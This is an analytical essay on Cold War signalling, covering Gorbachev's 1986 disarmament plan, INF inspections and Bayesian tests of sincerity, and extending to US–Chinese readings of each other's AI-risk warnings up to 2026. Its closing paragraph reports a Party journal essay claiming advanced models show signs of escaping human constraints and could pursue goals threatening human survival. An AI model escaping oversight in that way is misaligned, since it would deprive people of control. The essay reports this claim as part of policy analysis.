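Soviet officers drafted Gorbachev's disarmament plan before he met Reagan. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace it to the spring of 1985, when Marshal Akhromeev told Korniyenko, the deputy foreign minister, that a few General Staff experts were secretly working on a programme to eliminate all nuclear weapons. They had a draft by midsummer but held it back until after the Geneva summit in November, when they thought Gorbachev was most likely to accept it. A general then took it to him on holiday by the Black Sea, and he approved it.

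Akhromeev and Korniyenko could support abolition without expecting it to happen. Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, wrote that the drafters put the chance of American acceptance close to zero. They thought a refusal would give Moscow a strong negotiating position and a propaganda success. General Viktor Starodubov, a Soviet arms control expert, recalled that Akhromeev had also reasoned that if Washington did accept, the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons.

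American generals shared this worry. When Reagan asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff in late 1986 to plan for a world without ballistic missiles, the head of the army said that modernising the ground forces in time would cost an estimated $180 billion (Wilson 2025, *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*).

Starodubov published his account in 2007 in his book *From Disarmament to Capitulation*, so he had some reason to portray Akhromeev as a hard bargainer whom the politicians later let down. Akhromeev may also have meant what he proposed. He later told Hines and colleagues that by the early 1970s even conservative generals had seen no real military use for nuclear weapons. An officer who believed that would have been glad to get rid of them, especially if the Soviet Union could keep its tanks.

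Gorbachev thought Reagan might accept the plan. In Grachev's view, Gorbachev had also "trapped" his own military by adopting it, because officers who had proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons could hardly object to eliminating half.

Anatoly Chernyaev, who became Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant the following month, wrote in his diary on 18 January that Gorbachev really seemed to have decided to end the arms race "at all costs", because nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely, and because the arms race was exhausting the country. In his memoirs, by which time he may have understood Akhromeev's motives better, he called the plan mainly military propaganda. But the diary is better evidence of how the announcement struck a sympathetic official in Moscow. In the diary passage that Savranskaya and Blanton quote, he did not mention a fear of nuclear war.

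### How Washington chose to test the offer

Reagan publicly welcomed the plan the same day and described it as a response to his own proposals (Reagan Library, 1986). His advisers argued about it for the next three weeks. In the US Department of Defense's *Choosing a Response to the Gorbachev Proposal*, Caspar Weinberger told the president that Gorbachev's proposals were "essentially warmed-over Soviet ideas" and that Gorbachev wanted to kill SDI. Kenneth Adelman, the arms control director, agreed that this was the aim, and in *Responding to Gorbachev's January Proposal* (1986) he described Reagan's own vision of a nuclear-free world as the "bait".

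Shultz wanted to negotiate. In *Responding to Gorbachev's Arms Control Proposal* (Shultz, 1986), he warned Reagan that some people would call the plan cynical propaganda, and added, "Who knows". He thought a detailed American counter-proposal would be useful either way, since it would lead to an agreement if Gorbachev was serious and help Washington answer him in public if he was not. NZPA-Reuter's *Not all smokescreen, propaganda* reported that arms control specialists at Western embassies in Moscow found something new in the plan. Gorbachev seemed to have dropped the old Soviet argument that the SS-20s were there to counter British and French weapons.

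Some officials would have opposed the plan even if they had been certain that Gorbachev meant it. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, called Reagan's dream of a world without nuclear weapons "a total delusion". A staff paper attached to *Background Material for the February 3 NSPG Meeting on Responding to Gorbachev* (Poindexter, 1986) warned that NATO depended on nuclear weapons and that conventional forces of equal deterrent value would be far more expensive. Thatcher wrote to Reagan that a nuclear-free world would favour the East. Calling the plan propaganda let people with these views oppose it without openly contradicting the president.

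The advisers met Reagan on 3 February. According to the minutes of the National Security Planning Group (1986), several of them wanted to test what Gorbachev had said about inspection. Adelman suggested offering a draft treaty on medium-range missiles, so that if Moscow backed away from inspection, Washington could challenge it to live up to its speeches. CIA director William Casey also wanted to test whether the Soviets were serious about verification. Weinberger wanted a vigorous argument about it "to smoke them out". Inspection was a sensible test because Soviet governments had resisted it for thirty years.

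In the minutes, Reagan said that the United States should make the Soviets expose "the fact that they are not really serious". He sounds more hopeful in his diary that day, where he wrote that some people had wanted to call the plan a publicity stunt and that he had said no. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) suggests that he took a harder line in the meeting for the benefit of the sceptics. In both the minutes and the diary, he recommended accepting the goal and seeing whether Moscow would agree to the details.

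On 22 February Reagan replied to Gorbachev, endorsing abolition and proposing to eliminate all medium-range missiles within three years. But the White House told its negotiators not to discuss the later stages of Gorbachev's plan, and told officials not to call the Soviet ideas "Gorbachev proposals". Moscow dismissed the American offer as propaganda, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Get New U.S. Arms Plan, Call It Propaganda*. In April Gorbachev asked visiting congressmen why Americans did not "catch Gorbachev at his word" if they thought he was making propaganda.

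### The test moratorium and the seismic stations

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima and five months before Gorbachev published his plan. It offered to continue the moratorium beyond the end of the year if the United States joined in, but the Reagan administration declined. Gorbachev announced a three-month extension anyway, as The Press' *N-weapons gone by 2000?* (1986) reported, and kept extending the moratorium until February 1987.

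American officials objected that Moscow had rushed through a series of tests beforehand and could easily pause. This objection was reasonable in August 1985 but weakened every month, because Soviet designers could not test new warheads for a year and a half while American designers could. But Moscow lost only time, since it gave up no weapons and could resume testing whenever it chose, as it eventually did.

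Vladislav Zubok writes in the Boston Review that Gorbachev and his advisers also used the moratorium to win the support of Western campaigners for a nuclear freeze. He quotes the historian Matthew Evangelista, who credits the disarmament movement itself with the idea of the moratorium and especially with its continuation after Washington refused to take part.

In July 1986 Velikhov arranged for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Vibrations from an explosion fade with distance, so instruments close to a test site can detect small tests that distant ones would miss. They also record how the local rock carries vibrations, which helps scientists interpret readings taken elsewhere.

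The stations recorded no Soviet tests at first because the Soviet Union was not testing, and when it resumed, the Americans had to switch the stations off during tests. Moscow therefore revealed much less than it would have under a test-ban treaty. Still, it had let foreigners with scientific instruments into one of the most secret parts of the country, whereas Khrushchev had refused to allow more than three brief inspections a year. The Reagan administration was not a party to the arrangement and continued testing.

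### Inspectors at Stockholm

In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, 35 states agreed to announce their large military exercises in advance. They also agreed that any of them could demand to inspect military activity on another's territory in Europe, and that the host could not refuse. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year.

In 1955 the Soviet government had offered to let inspectors watch for preparations for an attack, but only from fixed posts. Under the Stockholm agreement, foreign officers could arrive at short notice and choose where to look, except in certain restricted areas. The Soviet Union had never before accepted on-site inspection of its conventional forces.

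The agreement required Moscow to give up some secrecy, but no troops or weapons. Zubok writes that Akhromeev and other commanders resisted on-site inspection until the political leaders overruled them. Akhromeev then went to Stockholm to announce the change. He had approved of inspection in a plan that he did not expect anyone to carry out, but he was less willing to accept it when foreign officers were actually going to come.

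At the February meeting, Shultz said that Washington should insist on verification in the Stockholm talks too, and seven months later Moscow agreed to it. In August 1987, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk under that agreement.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, abolished all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

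Gorbachev's January plan had covered medium-range missiles only in Europe. At the February meeting Weinberger had opposed one of the proposed American replies because it would have accepted the 510 SS-20 warheads in Asia, which were mobile and could still be used against Europe. Moscow later agreed to eliminate those missiles as well. In February 1987 it also stopped insisting that any agreement on medium-range missiles include limits on SDI. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, a memorandum by Alexander Yakovlev persuaded Gorbachev. Yakovlev argued mostly from the American political calendar, saying that Gorbachev had to sign the medium-range treaty soon if he wanted a bigger one on long-range weapons before Reagan left office.

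In late March 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", which was more than the Americans would accept. The final rules were still very intrusive. Inspectors first checked the number of missiles each side had declared, a check Khrushchev had never allowed. They watched the missiles being destroyed, and for 13 years they could visit former missile bases at short notice. American monitors lived outside the factory at Votkinsk where Soviet workers had assembled the SS-20.

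The Soviet Union had earlier objected that counting the remaining missiles would give an enemy a list of targets. That objection mattered less when no missiles of these types would remain. But a government that still cared mainly about secrecy would hardly have offered to let inspectors go wherever they wanted.

Soviet commanders were angriest about the Oka, a new missile that had flown only 400 kilometres in tests and so seemed to fall outside the treaty. In April 1987 Shultz told Gorbachev that if the treaty did not cover the Oka, the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. Gorbachev agreed to include it, which meant destroying 239 missiles. When he complained that the Americans kept forcing him to make concessions, Shultz replied, "I'm weeping for you." Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had kept Akhromeev out of the discussion of the Oka.

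The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In May a young West German flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov and many other senior officers. If Gorbachev had wanted only propaganda, he would have had little reason to quarrel with his high command over a missile that most foreigners had never heard of.

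The concession was slightly less one-sided than the generals said. Savranskaya and Blanton found papers for an October 1987 meeting of senior Soviet officials that gave the real range of a modified Oka as up to 600 kilometres. The drafters recommended not telling the Americans, only two months before the Soviet government signed the most intrusive inspection agreement it had ever accepted.

Moscow also secured the removal of the Pershing II, which Gorbachev described as "a gun pressed to our temple". His supporters in the military thought this justified the unequal numbers. They could argue that one Pershing near the Soviet border was worth more than several older Soviet missiles that could not reach the United States. Both powers kept thousands of long-range warheads that could still destroy Europe, and the Soviet government still worried about what NATO would deploy instead. Akhromeev warned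 in *Pravda* that it would be "impermissible" for NATO to replace the lost missiles with new ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Warn NATO Not to Boost Nuclear Forces*.

Jack Matlock, by then ambassador in Moscow, came to see the Soviet position on verification as a symbol of growing trust. Other Americans were slower to change their minds. In a January 1987 memorandum, Robert Gates, acting head of the CIA, warned that Moscow could take better advantage of a world without ballistic missiles than most people realised, although he thought Moscow was highly unlikely to agree to one. Wilson reads the memorandum as showing that Gates feared a trap.

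### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The government resettled large numbers of people and sent in troops on a scale that reminded many officials of the Second World War. Shevardnadze later said that the disaster "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Zubok argues that it made Soviet leaders see disarmament as a moral duty for the first time and pushed Gorbachev to seek a breakthrough in arms control.

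Chernobyl can explain only part of the Soviet shift on disarmament and inspection. The test moratorium and the January plan came before the accident, as did Gorbachev's statement, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Propose Ban on A-Arms*, that he was ready to accept on-site verification. The seismic stations and the Stockholm agreement came afterwards. The accident may have helped Gorbachev overcome resistance to inspection, particularly since the Soviet government's initial secrecy about it had caused embarrassment around the world.

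Gorbachev also made use of the Chernobyl accident. In his first televised speech about it, on 14 May, he extended the test moratorium until August. Zubok thinks Gorbachev used the accident at home to discredit the heroic image of Soviet nuclear power. When Richard Nixon visited Moscow that summer, Gorbachev told him that a weaker country could kill its enemy slowly by detonating all its weapons on its own territory. Chernobyl had made that argument easier to believe because its fallout crossed several borders.

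The fear of accidents seems to have lasted. In GBH's *Interview with Georgi Shakhnazarov, 1987* (1987), an official who became one of Gorbachev's close aides named accidents, including one involving SDI, as his greatest worry. He was speaking to American television, but if he had wanted to blame Washington for the danger of war, warning of an American attack would have served him better.

### What Gorbachev said about nuclear winter

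Gorbachev made his most striking statements about his own fear after he had lost power. In August 1994 the physicist Yuri Smirnov asked him about taking charge of the nuclear button. Gorbachev said he had known that a thousandth of the accumulated weapons could destroy every living thing on Earth. He added, "And I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" In the same interview he described an exercise in which a control panel signalled that missiles were flying towards the Soviet Union and he was supposed to order retaliation. He said he had refused to press the button "even for training purposes".

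Both stories come from one interview, more than nine years after Gorbachev took office. Zubok, who quotes it, gives no date for the exercise and cites no other witness. The evidence for Brezhnev's trembling hand in 1972 is somewhat better, because General Danilevich stood close enough to see it and had no need to make Brezhnev look humane. Gorbachev was describing his own conscience, and by 1994 his reputation depended largely on having ended the arms race.

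His figure was also wrong. Von Hippel puts the two superpowers' arsenals at about 60,000 warheads in 1986, so a thousandth would have been about 60. Nobody has shown that so few could end life on Earth. His claim was even more extreme than the one Moiseev published in 1984, when Velikhov's campaign was at its height. Velikhov was one of Gorbachev's advisers after Geneva, so Gorbachev may have believed an exaggeration that Soviet scientists had been spreading abroad.

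In 2000 Gorbachev went further, saying in Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* that American and Russian models had shown that a nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to all life, and that this knowledge "was a great stimulus to us". He was then leading an international environmental organisation. The interviewer had just asked him to compare the nuclear danger with the environmental one, and nuclear winter was an ideal example for connecting the two.

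The records from the 1980s support the more modest claim that Gorbachev dreaded nuclear war. In May 1986 he told a closed meeting of Soviet diplomats that a world war had become "the absolute evil" and that nobody could win one. He had no foreign audience to impress, though he wanted the diplomats to follow his new policy. Neither Zubok nor Savranskaya and Blanton cite a document from 1985 to 1987 in which he gives nuclear winter as a reason to disarm. After Reykjavik he assured the Politburo that the Soviet Union would keep its ability to retaliate and would not cut its defence spending, so his dread of nuclear war had not yet made him willing to disarm alone.

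Gorbachev probably feared nuclear war and had probably heard about nuclear winter. The research may have strengthened a fear he already had. The claim that it moved him to act is based on his own memory.

### The economy, reform and the case for calling it tactics

Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told his colleagues that the Soviet Union was "at the limit of our capabilities" and that another round of the arms race would put unbelievable pressure on the economy. American analysts noticed this motive in an assessment released by the CIA, which described him as using arms control to reduce foreign threats and so weaken the case for military spending at home. On this reading the concessions were tactical, but Gorbachev still needed the agreements to work, because a more suspicious West would have kept arming.

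Gorbachev concentrated on nuclear weapons, but a government that wanted only to save money would have started with the army. Nuclear weapons were relatively cheap, as the White House staff had pointed out to Reagan, and the Oka missiles were expensive to destroy. Zubok thinks the economy mattered less than Gorbachev's wish to reform the country. Ending the confrontation with the West gave him a reason to loosen controls at home, and success abroad gave him prestige to use against his opponents. Zubok also sees a utopian streak in him that went well beyond political calculation.

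The sceptics' most serious worry was that Gorbachev would remove the nuclear weapons protecting Western Europe and keep the larger army. If Starodubov remembered correctly, Akhromeev had seen this as an advantage of the January plan. But Gorbachev told his advisers in the spring of 1986 that he was prepared to deal with conventional weapons too, and by May 1987 he was admitting that the Soviet Union had more of them in Europe. In December 1988 he announced at the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men, without asking NATO for anything in return.

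## Which signs separated belief from propaganda in the Cold War cases

Western officials inferred what Moscow really feared from its speeches, peace campaigns, missile programmes and responses to inspection requests. Some of these signs were much more informative than others. A sign helps separate belief from propaganda only if a government that sincerely feared the catastrophe would be more likely to produce it than one that had invented the fear.

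### How far a sign should move a judgment

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, gives the size of the effect:

odds after the sign = odds before it × (chance of the sign if sincere ÷ chance of the sign if bluffing)

Suppose an analyst thinks a state is as likely to be sincere as bluffing, so the prior odds of sincerity are 1 to 1. Its leader then gives a speech about the horrors of nuclear war. If 90 per cent of sincere states and 80 per cent of bluffing states would give such a speech, the posterior odds are 1.125 to 1. The analyst should now put the chance of sincerity at 53 per cent, up only slightly from 50 per cent.

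Suppose a rival asks the state to admit inspectors, and that 30 per cent of sincere states would agree but only 3 per cent of bluffing ones would. If the state agrees, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the chance that it is sincere rises from 50 to 91 per cent. If it refuses, the ratio is 70/97, or about 0.72, and the chance falls only to 42 per cent. All these percentages are illustrative, because nobody has a large enough sample of states to measure the real ones.

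A refusal is weaker evidence about a state's sincerity than an acceptance, because most sincere states would refuse too. In this example only 16.5 per cent of states would accept, so a large rise in the analyst's confidence that those states are sincere balances a small fall in confidence about each of the other 83.5 per cent.

Repeated refusals are also easy to overcount. An analyst who treated ten refusals as independent evidence would multiply the odds that the state was sincere by 0.72 ten times and end up 96 per cent sure that it was bluffing. But if the state refused every time for the same reason, as Moscow may have done around 1960 to hide its missile weakness, the later refusals add little evidence to the first.

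### A state that is both afraid and opportunistic

A two-way test leaves no room for exploited fear, which can produce the same evidence of propaganda as a bluff.

Suppose an analyst considers three explanations equally likely: the state is afraid and is not exploiting its fear, it has invented the fear, or it is exploiting a real one. A defector then reveals a secret order to start a peace campaign. Perhaps 10 per cent of governments that fit the first explanation would issue such an order, and 90 per cent of those that fit either of the others. The probability of the first explanation then falls from 33 to 5 per cent, while each of the others rises to 47 per cent. The probability that the fear is real, whether or not the state is exploiting it, falls only from 67 to 53 per cent.

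The order does not change the odds between invented fear and real fear that was exploited. An analyst who had considered only plain sincerity and bluff, at even odds, would have lowered the probability of sincerity from 50 to 10 per cent and wrongly concluded that the fear was almost certainly fake.

### The cases compared

| Case | Public claim | Private evidence | Use as propaganda | Costly action | Rival's reading | Later verdict |
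|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Appeal, 1950 | Governments must ban the atomic bomb | Thin; Stalin may have feared a clash with the United States | Heavy, with quotas for signatures | None | A hoax and a smoke screen | Use certain, fear unproven |
| Khrushchev's proposals, 1955–1963 | All states should disarm | Physicists alarmed in 1954; Khrushchev confident in his missiles in 1959 | Heavy for the sweeping plans | Troop cut of 1960, suspended in 1961 | Mostly propaganda | He did not want war; how much he feared it is unclear |
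| General Staff doctrine, 1968–1981 | Soviet forces could fight and win | Secret studies forecast catastrophe | Confident doctrine hid the fear | Expensive systems for rapid launch | Pipes thought Moscow expected to win | Analysts and Brezhnev afraid, many field commanders not |
| Campaigns against NATO weapons, 1977–1983 | New Western weapons bring war closer | Orders to campaign, which reveal little about fear | Heavy | None; no offer to give up tanks | Reagan blamed foreign agents | Moscow helped a movement that it did not control |
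| War scare, 1981–1984 | Washington is making war more likely | RYaN and a secret air alert, but no alarm in the Politburo | Yes, against the new missiles | Armed aircraft on alert; army trucks kept from the harvest | Mainly propaganda | Real worry, but top leaders probably expected no imminent attack |
| Nuclear winter, 1983–1986 | Even 100 megatons could end human life | Scientists admitted errors in private | Heavy abroad, light at home | None known | Weinberger saw only propaganda | Danger real, claim exaggerated, leaders' belief unknown |
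| Reagan's abolitionism, 1983–1986 | Nuclear weapons should disappear | Diary and secret minutes agree | He used it to defend SDI | Offered to give up ballistic missiles but not SDI | Gorbachev wavered between a dream and a first-strike plan | Sincere about both abolition and SDI |
| Gorbachev's plan, 1985–1987 | Abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 | Alarm at a closed meeting in 1986 | Yes | Intrusive inspection and unequal cuts | Reagan's advisers disagreed | Serious about disarmament; fear was one motive of several |

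The rivals were usually right that the other side was using fear as propaganda. Their most common mistake was to conclude from this that the fear wasn't real. The Soviet General Staff misled its rivals in the opposite way, by hiding its fear instead of publicizing it.

### Speeches, and who pays for them

Public speeches were the weakest sign of belief, because Stalin, Khrushchev and Gorbachev all appealed for nuclear disarmament while holding very different private positions. A speech was better evidence when it could hurt the speaker at home. Malenkov's 1954 warning gave his rivals grounds to attack him, and a leader who had made up the danger to impress foreigners would have had little reason to take that risk.

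Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, argues that American officials looked for this kind of personal risk. He uses archives to examine nine Soviet attempts at reassurance. By his coding, American policymakers believed five: the two rounds of strategic arms talks in the 1970s, the troop cuts of 1960 and 1988, and the 1975 Helsinki Accords, in which Moscow accepted human rights provisions that worried the KGB. They disbelieved the May 1955 disarmament plan, a 1956 troop cut, the 1955 treaty that ended the occupation of Austria, and a 1972 agreement on principles for relations between the superpowers.

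In Bowen's account, expense alone did not persuade Washington, because an autocrat could pass the cost on to the population. Officials were more likely to believe a Soviet leader who went against the army, the security services or other powerful groups. But a leader who took too much risk could make them doubt that his policy would last. In 1988 Americans thought Gorbachev was sincere about cutting his army, but they feared that hardliners would overthrow him and reverse the cuts.

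This helps explain why Gorbachev's quarrel with his generals over the Oka missile is better evidence than his published plan. However, Bowen treats all nine signals as genuine, so his study can help explain when Americans recognised sincerity but cannot show how often a bluffing leader would have taken the same risks. Political risk also did not always persuade the Americans. Bowen thinks Soviet leaders took such a risk for the 1972 agreement, but the Nixon administration almost completely discounted it.

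### Scientists' candour and warnings at home

Candour, such as Stenchikov's correction of his own forecast, was good evidence of what the scientists believed but much weaker evidence of what the leaders believed, because the leaders might not have read or believed the research. A lack of candour proved little, because a scientist like Aleksandrov could exaggerate a danger that he sincerely feared.

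Moscow warned foreigners about nuclear winter much more than it warned its own citizens. A government that does this is probably trying to influence the foreigners, but the imbalance barely changes the odds that it is afraid, since a frightened government may also keep quiet at home. A frank warning to its own people, like the physicians' television broadcast of 1982, should slightly raise an observer's estimate of those odds.

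### Military programmes

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals that an actor can send "on the cheap" from what he called indices, according to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*. An index is behaviour that is hard to fake because it demands a lot from the actor or is closely tied to what the actor is. Weapons are expensive, but they are a poor index of motive if a frightened state and one planning a surprise attack would both build the same missile. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the missile is little evidence of either motive.

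The most useful military signs were those Soviet officials tried to hide, such as RYaN's secret orders, because a government faking fear for a Western audience would have wanted the West to notice them.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal credible. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next, or they can tie their hands by making commitments that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. Khrushchev's 1960 troop cut belongs mostly to the first type. According to Bowen, the Americans believed the cut was genuine but stayed wary of Soviet intentions, and in many cases they suspected that troop cuts made the Soviet army more effective on a nuclear battlefield.

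Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more types. One is reducible costs, which the sender incurs at the start but may later recover. In his experiments, all four types could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could do so when they were low. The food stockpile that American analysts watched for as a sign of Soviet belief in nuclear winter would have resembled a reducible cost. Any government would have paid a great deal to build one, but a government that thought the harvest might fail would have expected to recover some of the expense.

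### Acceptance of inspection

Gorbachev's acceptance of inspection in 1987 was the best sign in any of these cases. It was good evidence that he meant to keep the INF Treaty, because a government planning to cheat would have had much more to lose from the inspectors.

It was weaker evidence that he feared nuclear war, since he also had economic and political reasons to want a treaty. The same sign can have a likelihood ratio of 10 as evidence that a government will keep a treaty, but a ratio not far above 1 as evidence that it fears a catastrophe. Western officials often used "serious" to mean either.

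### Why sincere states hold back

Political scientists have also studied why two states that both want peace may fail to convince each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested a well-known model by Andrew Kydd. In the model, two players each choose whether to cooperate in each of two rounds. Each player is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type. A benign player does best when both cooperate, while a hostile player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates. Both types do worst when they cooperate and the other player cheats.

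A player's choice in the first round reveals whether it is benign or hostile when the stakes are in a middle range, where benign players cooperate and hostile ones do not. If the stakes are too low, a hostile player may also cooperate so that it can cheat later for a bigger prize, while stakes that are too high may deter even a benign player. Kydd argued that such a range always exists, however little the players trust each other, but that players with less trust need to start with smaller stakes.

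Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play the game for money. Each player knew only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round was worth between one-fifth and two times as much as the second. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves at the lowest first-round stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. If half the players were benign, those shares would mean that benign players were less than 1.5 times as likely as the others to cooperate at the lowest stakes, and between 5 and 6 times as likely at the highest.

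As Kydd predicted, pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But low trust reduced cooperation much more than his model of fully rational players implied. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

Khrushchev began with the highest possible stakes when he called for every state to abolish its army within four years. Western governments could have wanted peace and still refused, and so could Moscow when it refused their inspectors. Gorbachev came closer to Kydd's advice, moving from a test moratorium he could reverse to inspections of military exercises and then to the destruction of a whole class of missiles. The experiment's percentages cannot be applied to governments, because students playing for a dollar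 or two have no generals or voters to answer to. But the experiment is further reason not to take a refusal as proof of hostility.

### The objection that observers see what they expect

All of this assumes that observers let the evidence change their minds. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, stressed that decision-makers act on their image of a situation rather than on "objective" reality. He studied John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state. According to Bowen, Dulles often discounted friendly Soviet signals because he thought weakness had forced Moscow to send them. Someone who reasoned this way would take hostile Soviet acts as confirmation of the threat and friendly ones only as evidence that American pressure was working. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Eisenhower and Dulles did not change their view of the Soviet Union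 until 1956, three years after Stalin's death.

An official can follow Bayes' rule and still expect a bluff after seeing a strong sign of sincerity. If the official starts out 5 per cent confident that a state is sincere, a sign that is ten times as likely from a sincere state as from a bluffing one raises that confidence to only 34 per cent. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to 84 per cent, provided that it was independent of the first. Soviet concessions were not fully independent if economic trouble was behind all of them. But an official whose confidence does not change at all must either have been certain from the start or think that a bluffing state would be just as likely to do the same thing.

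Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents to examine how officials judged a rival's intentions. It compares British views of Nazi Germany with American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. Reagan and Shultz began to revise their opinion of Soviet intentions in 1987, partly because of the INF negotiations. The start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's proposals for competitive elections persuaded them in 1988. Weinberger never changed his mind, and wrote in 1990 that neither the INF treaty nor the withdrawal meant that Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs".

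In their joint estimates, the intelligence agencies called Gorbachev's policy tactical throughout 1987 and 1988, and they did not revise their view of his aims until mid-1989. Yarhi-Milo found that they inferred intentions mainly from military strength, which they knew how to measure. This reasoning could become circular, because they assumed hostile intentions when estimating future Soviet forces and then used those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions.

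Political leaders put more trust in their own impressions. Reagan repeatedly cited his private talks with Gorbachev as a reason to believe him. But Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler in September 1938 and thought him "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Yarhi-Milo does not try to judge which observers were right, but the contrast suggests that a good personal impression is a poor test of sincerity.

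The objection is therefore partly right, since prior beliefs made everyone slower to change their minds and kept Weinberger from changing his. But Reagan began his second term with a view of the Soviet Union closer to Weinberger's than to Shultz's, and he still changed it. Reagan and Weinberger had seen the same treaty and withdrawal, but Reagan had also spent many hours with Gorbachev, so the evidence that anyone could check may not have made the difference.

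One safeguard is to name the decisive signs in advance and say what would follow from them. In 1986 Weinberger had wanted to test Gorbachev on inspection, but he did not change his mind when Moscow accepted it. Although he had helped choose the test, nobody had made him say what he would conclude if Moscow passed.

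## Chinese and American suspicion of each other's warnings about AI, 2023–2026

Washington and Beijing cannot read each other's private records on artificial intelligence, so both rely on the kind of public signs that Weinberger and Shultz argued over. During the Cold War, most of the appeals came from Moscow and most of the suspicion from Washington. In September 2026, however, the loudest warnings came from American companies, and both the Chinese foreign ministry and the American president dismissed them.

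### Who speaks for China

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, in October 2023. One was that people should always keep AI under their control. Another opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The second was an obvious reference to the chip export limits that Washington had imposed a year earlier and tightened that same week.

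Chinese leaders have kept pairing these two demands. In July 2025 China announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes the plan as a promise to guide the technology's safe development worldwide. The organisation was founded in Shanghai in July 2026, on the eve of an international AI conference, according to Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary on Xi's speech there. Xi compared AI to a swift horse that should run both fast and steadily, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) notes that he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" that month.

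China gave up nothing by making these statements. It made them consistently over three years, which suggests a settled policy, but a government would have reason to repeat them whether it feared AI or only wanted better chips.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more specific in a signed essay of 13 September 2026. He listed six principal risks, including one to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that studies technological rivalry with China, points out that Chen began with hostile forces using synthetic audio and video to sharpen social divisions (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Chen warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could trigger unrest. His remedies were stronger Party leadership,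 tighter control of data and online information, and more home-grown technology.

The minister's fear is easy to believe, because preventing unrest is a large part of his job, but he mainly fears what people might do with AI. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, likewise argued that Beijing worries more immediately about humans using AI to tear society apart than about rogue machines.

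China's Cyberspace Administration, which controls online content, oversees an AI safety framework. The latest version, published in September 2026, includes losing control of AI among the risks. The planning agency and the industry ministry are promoting a plan to raise the use of AI agents and smart devices above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Lee sorts these bodies into a "control" side and a "speed" side, but acknowledges that they overlap.

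Chinese scientists have gone further than the ministries. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a 2023 international statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about superintelligence between Zeng and one of the newspaper's commentators. The monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI that Thorbecke cites.

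*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading Chinese researchers, found their views broadly reasonable but sometimes vague on details. China has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) thought its influence would depend on how it handled substantial domestic challenges and growing tension abroad.

Lee judges that the scientists most worried about advanced AI have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial agencies. The Soviet physicists of 1954 were in a similar position, and their alarm was a poor guide to what Khrushchev believed.

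### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay signed Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival.

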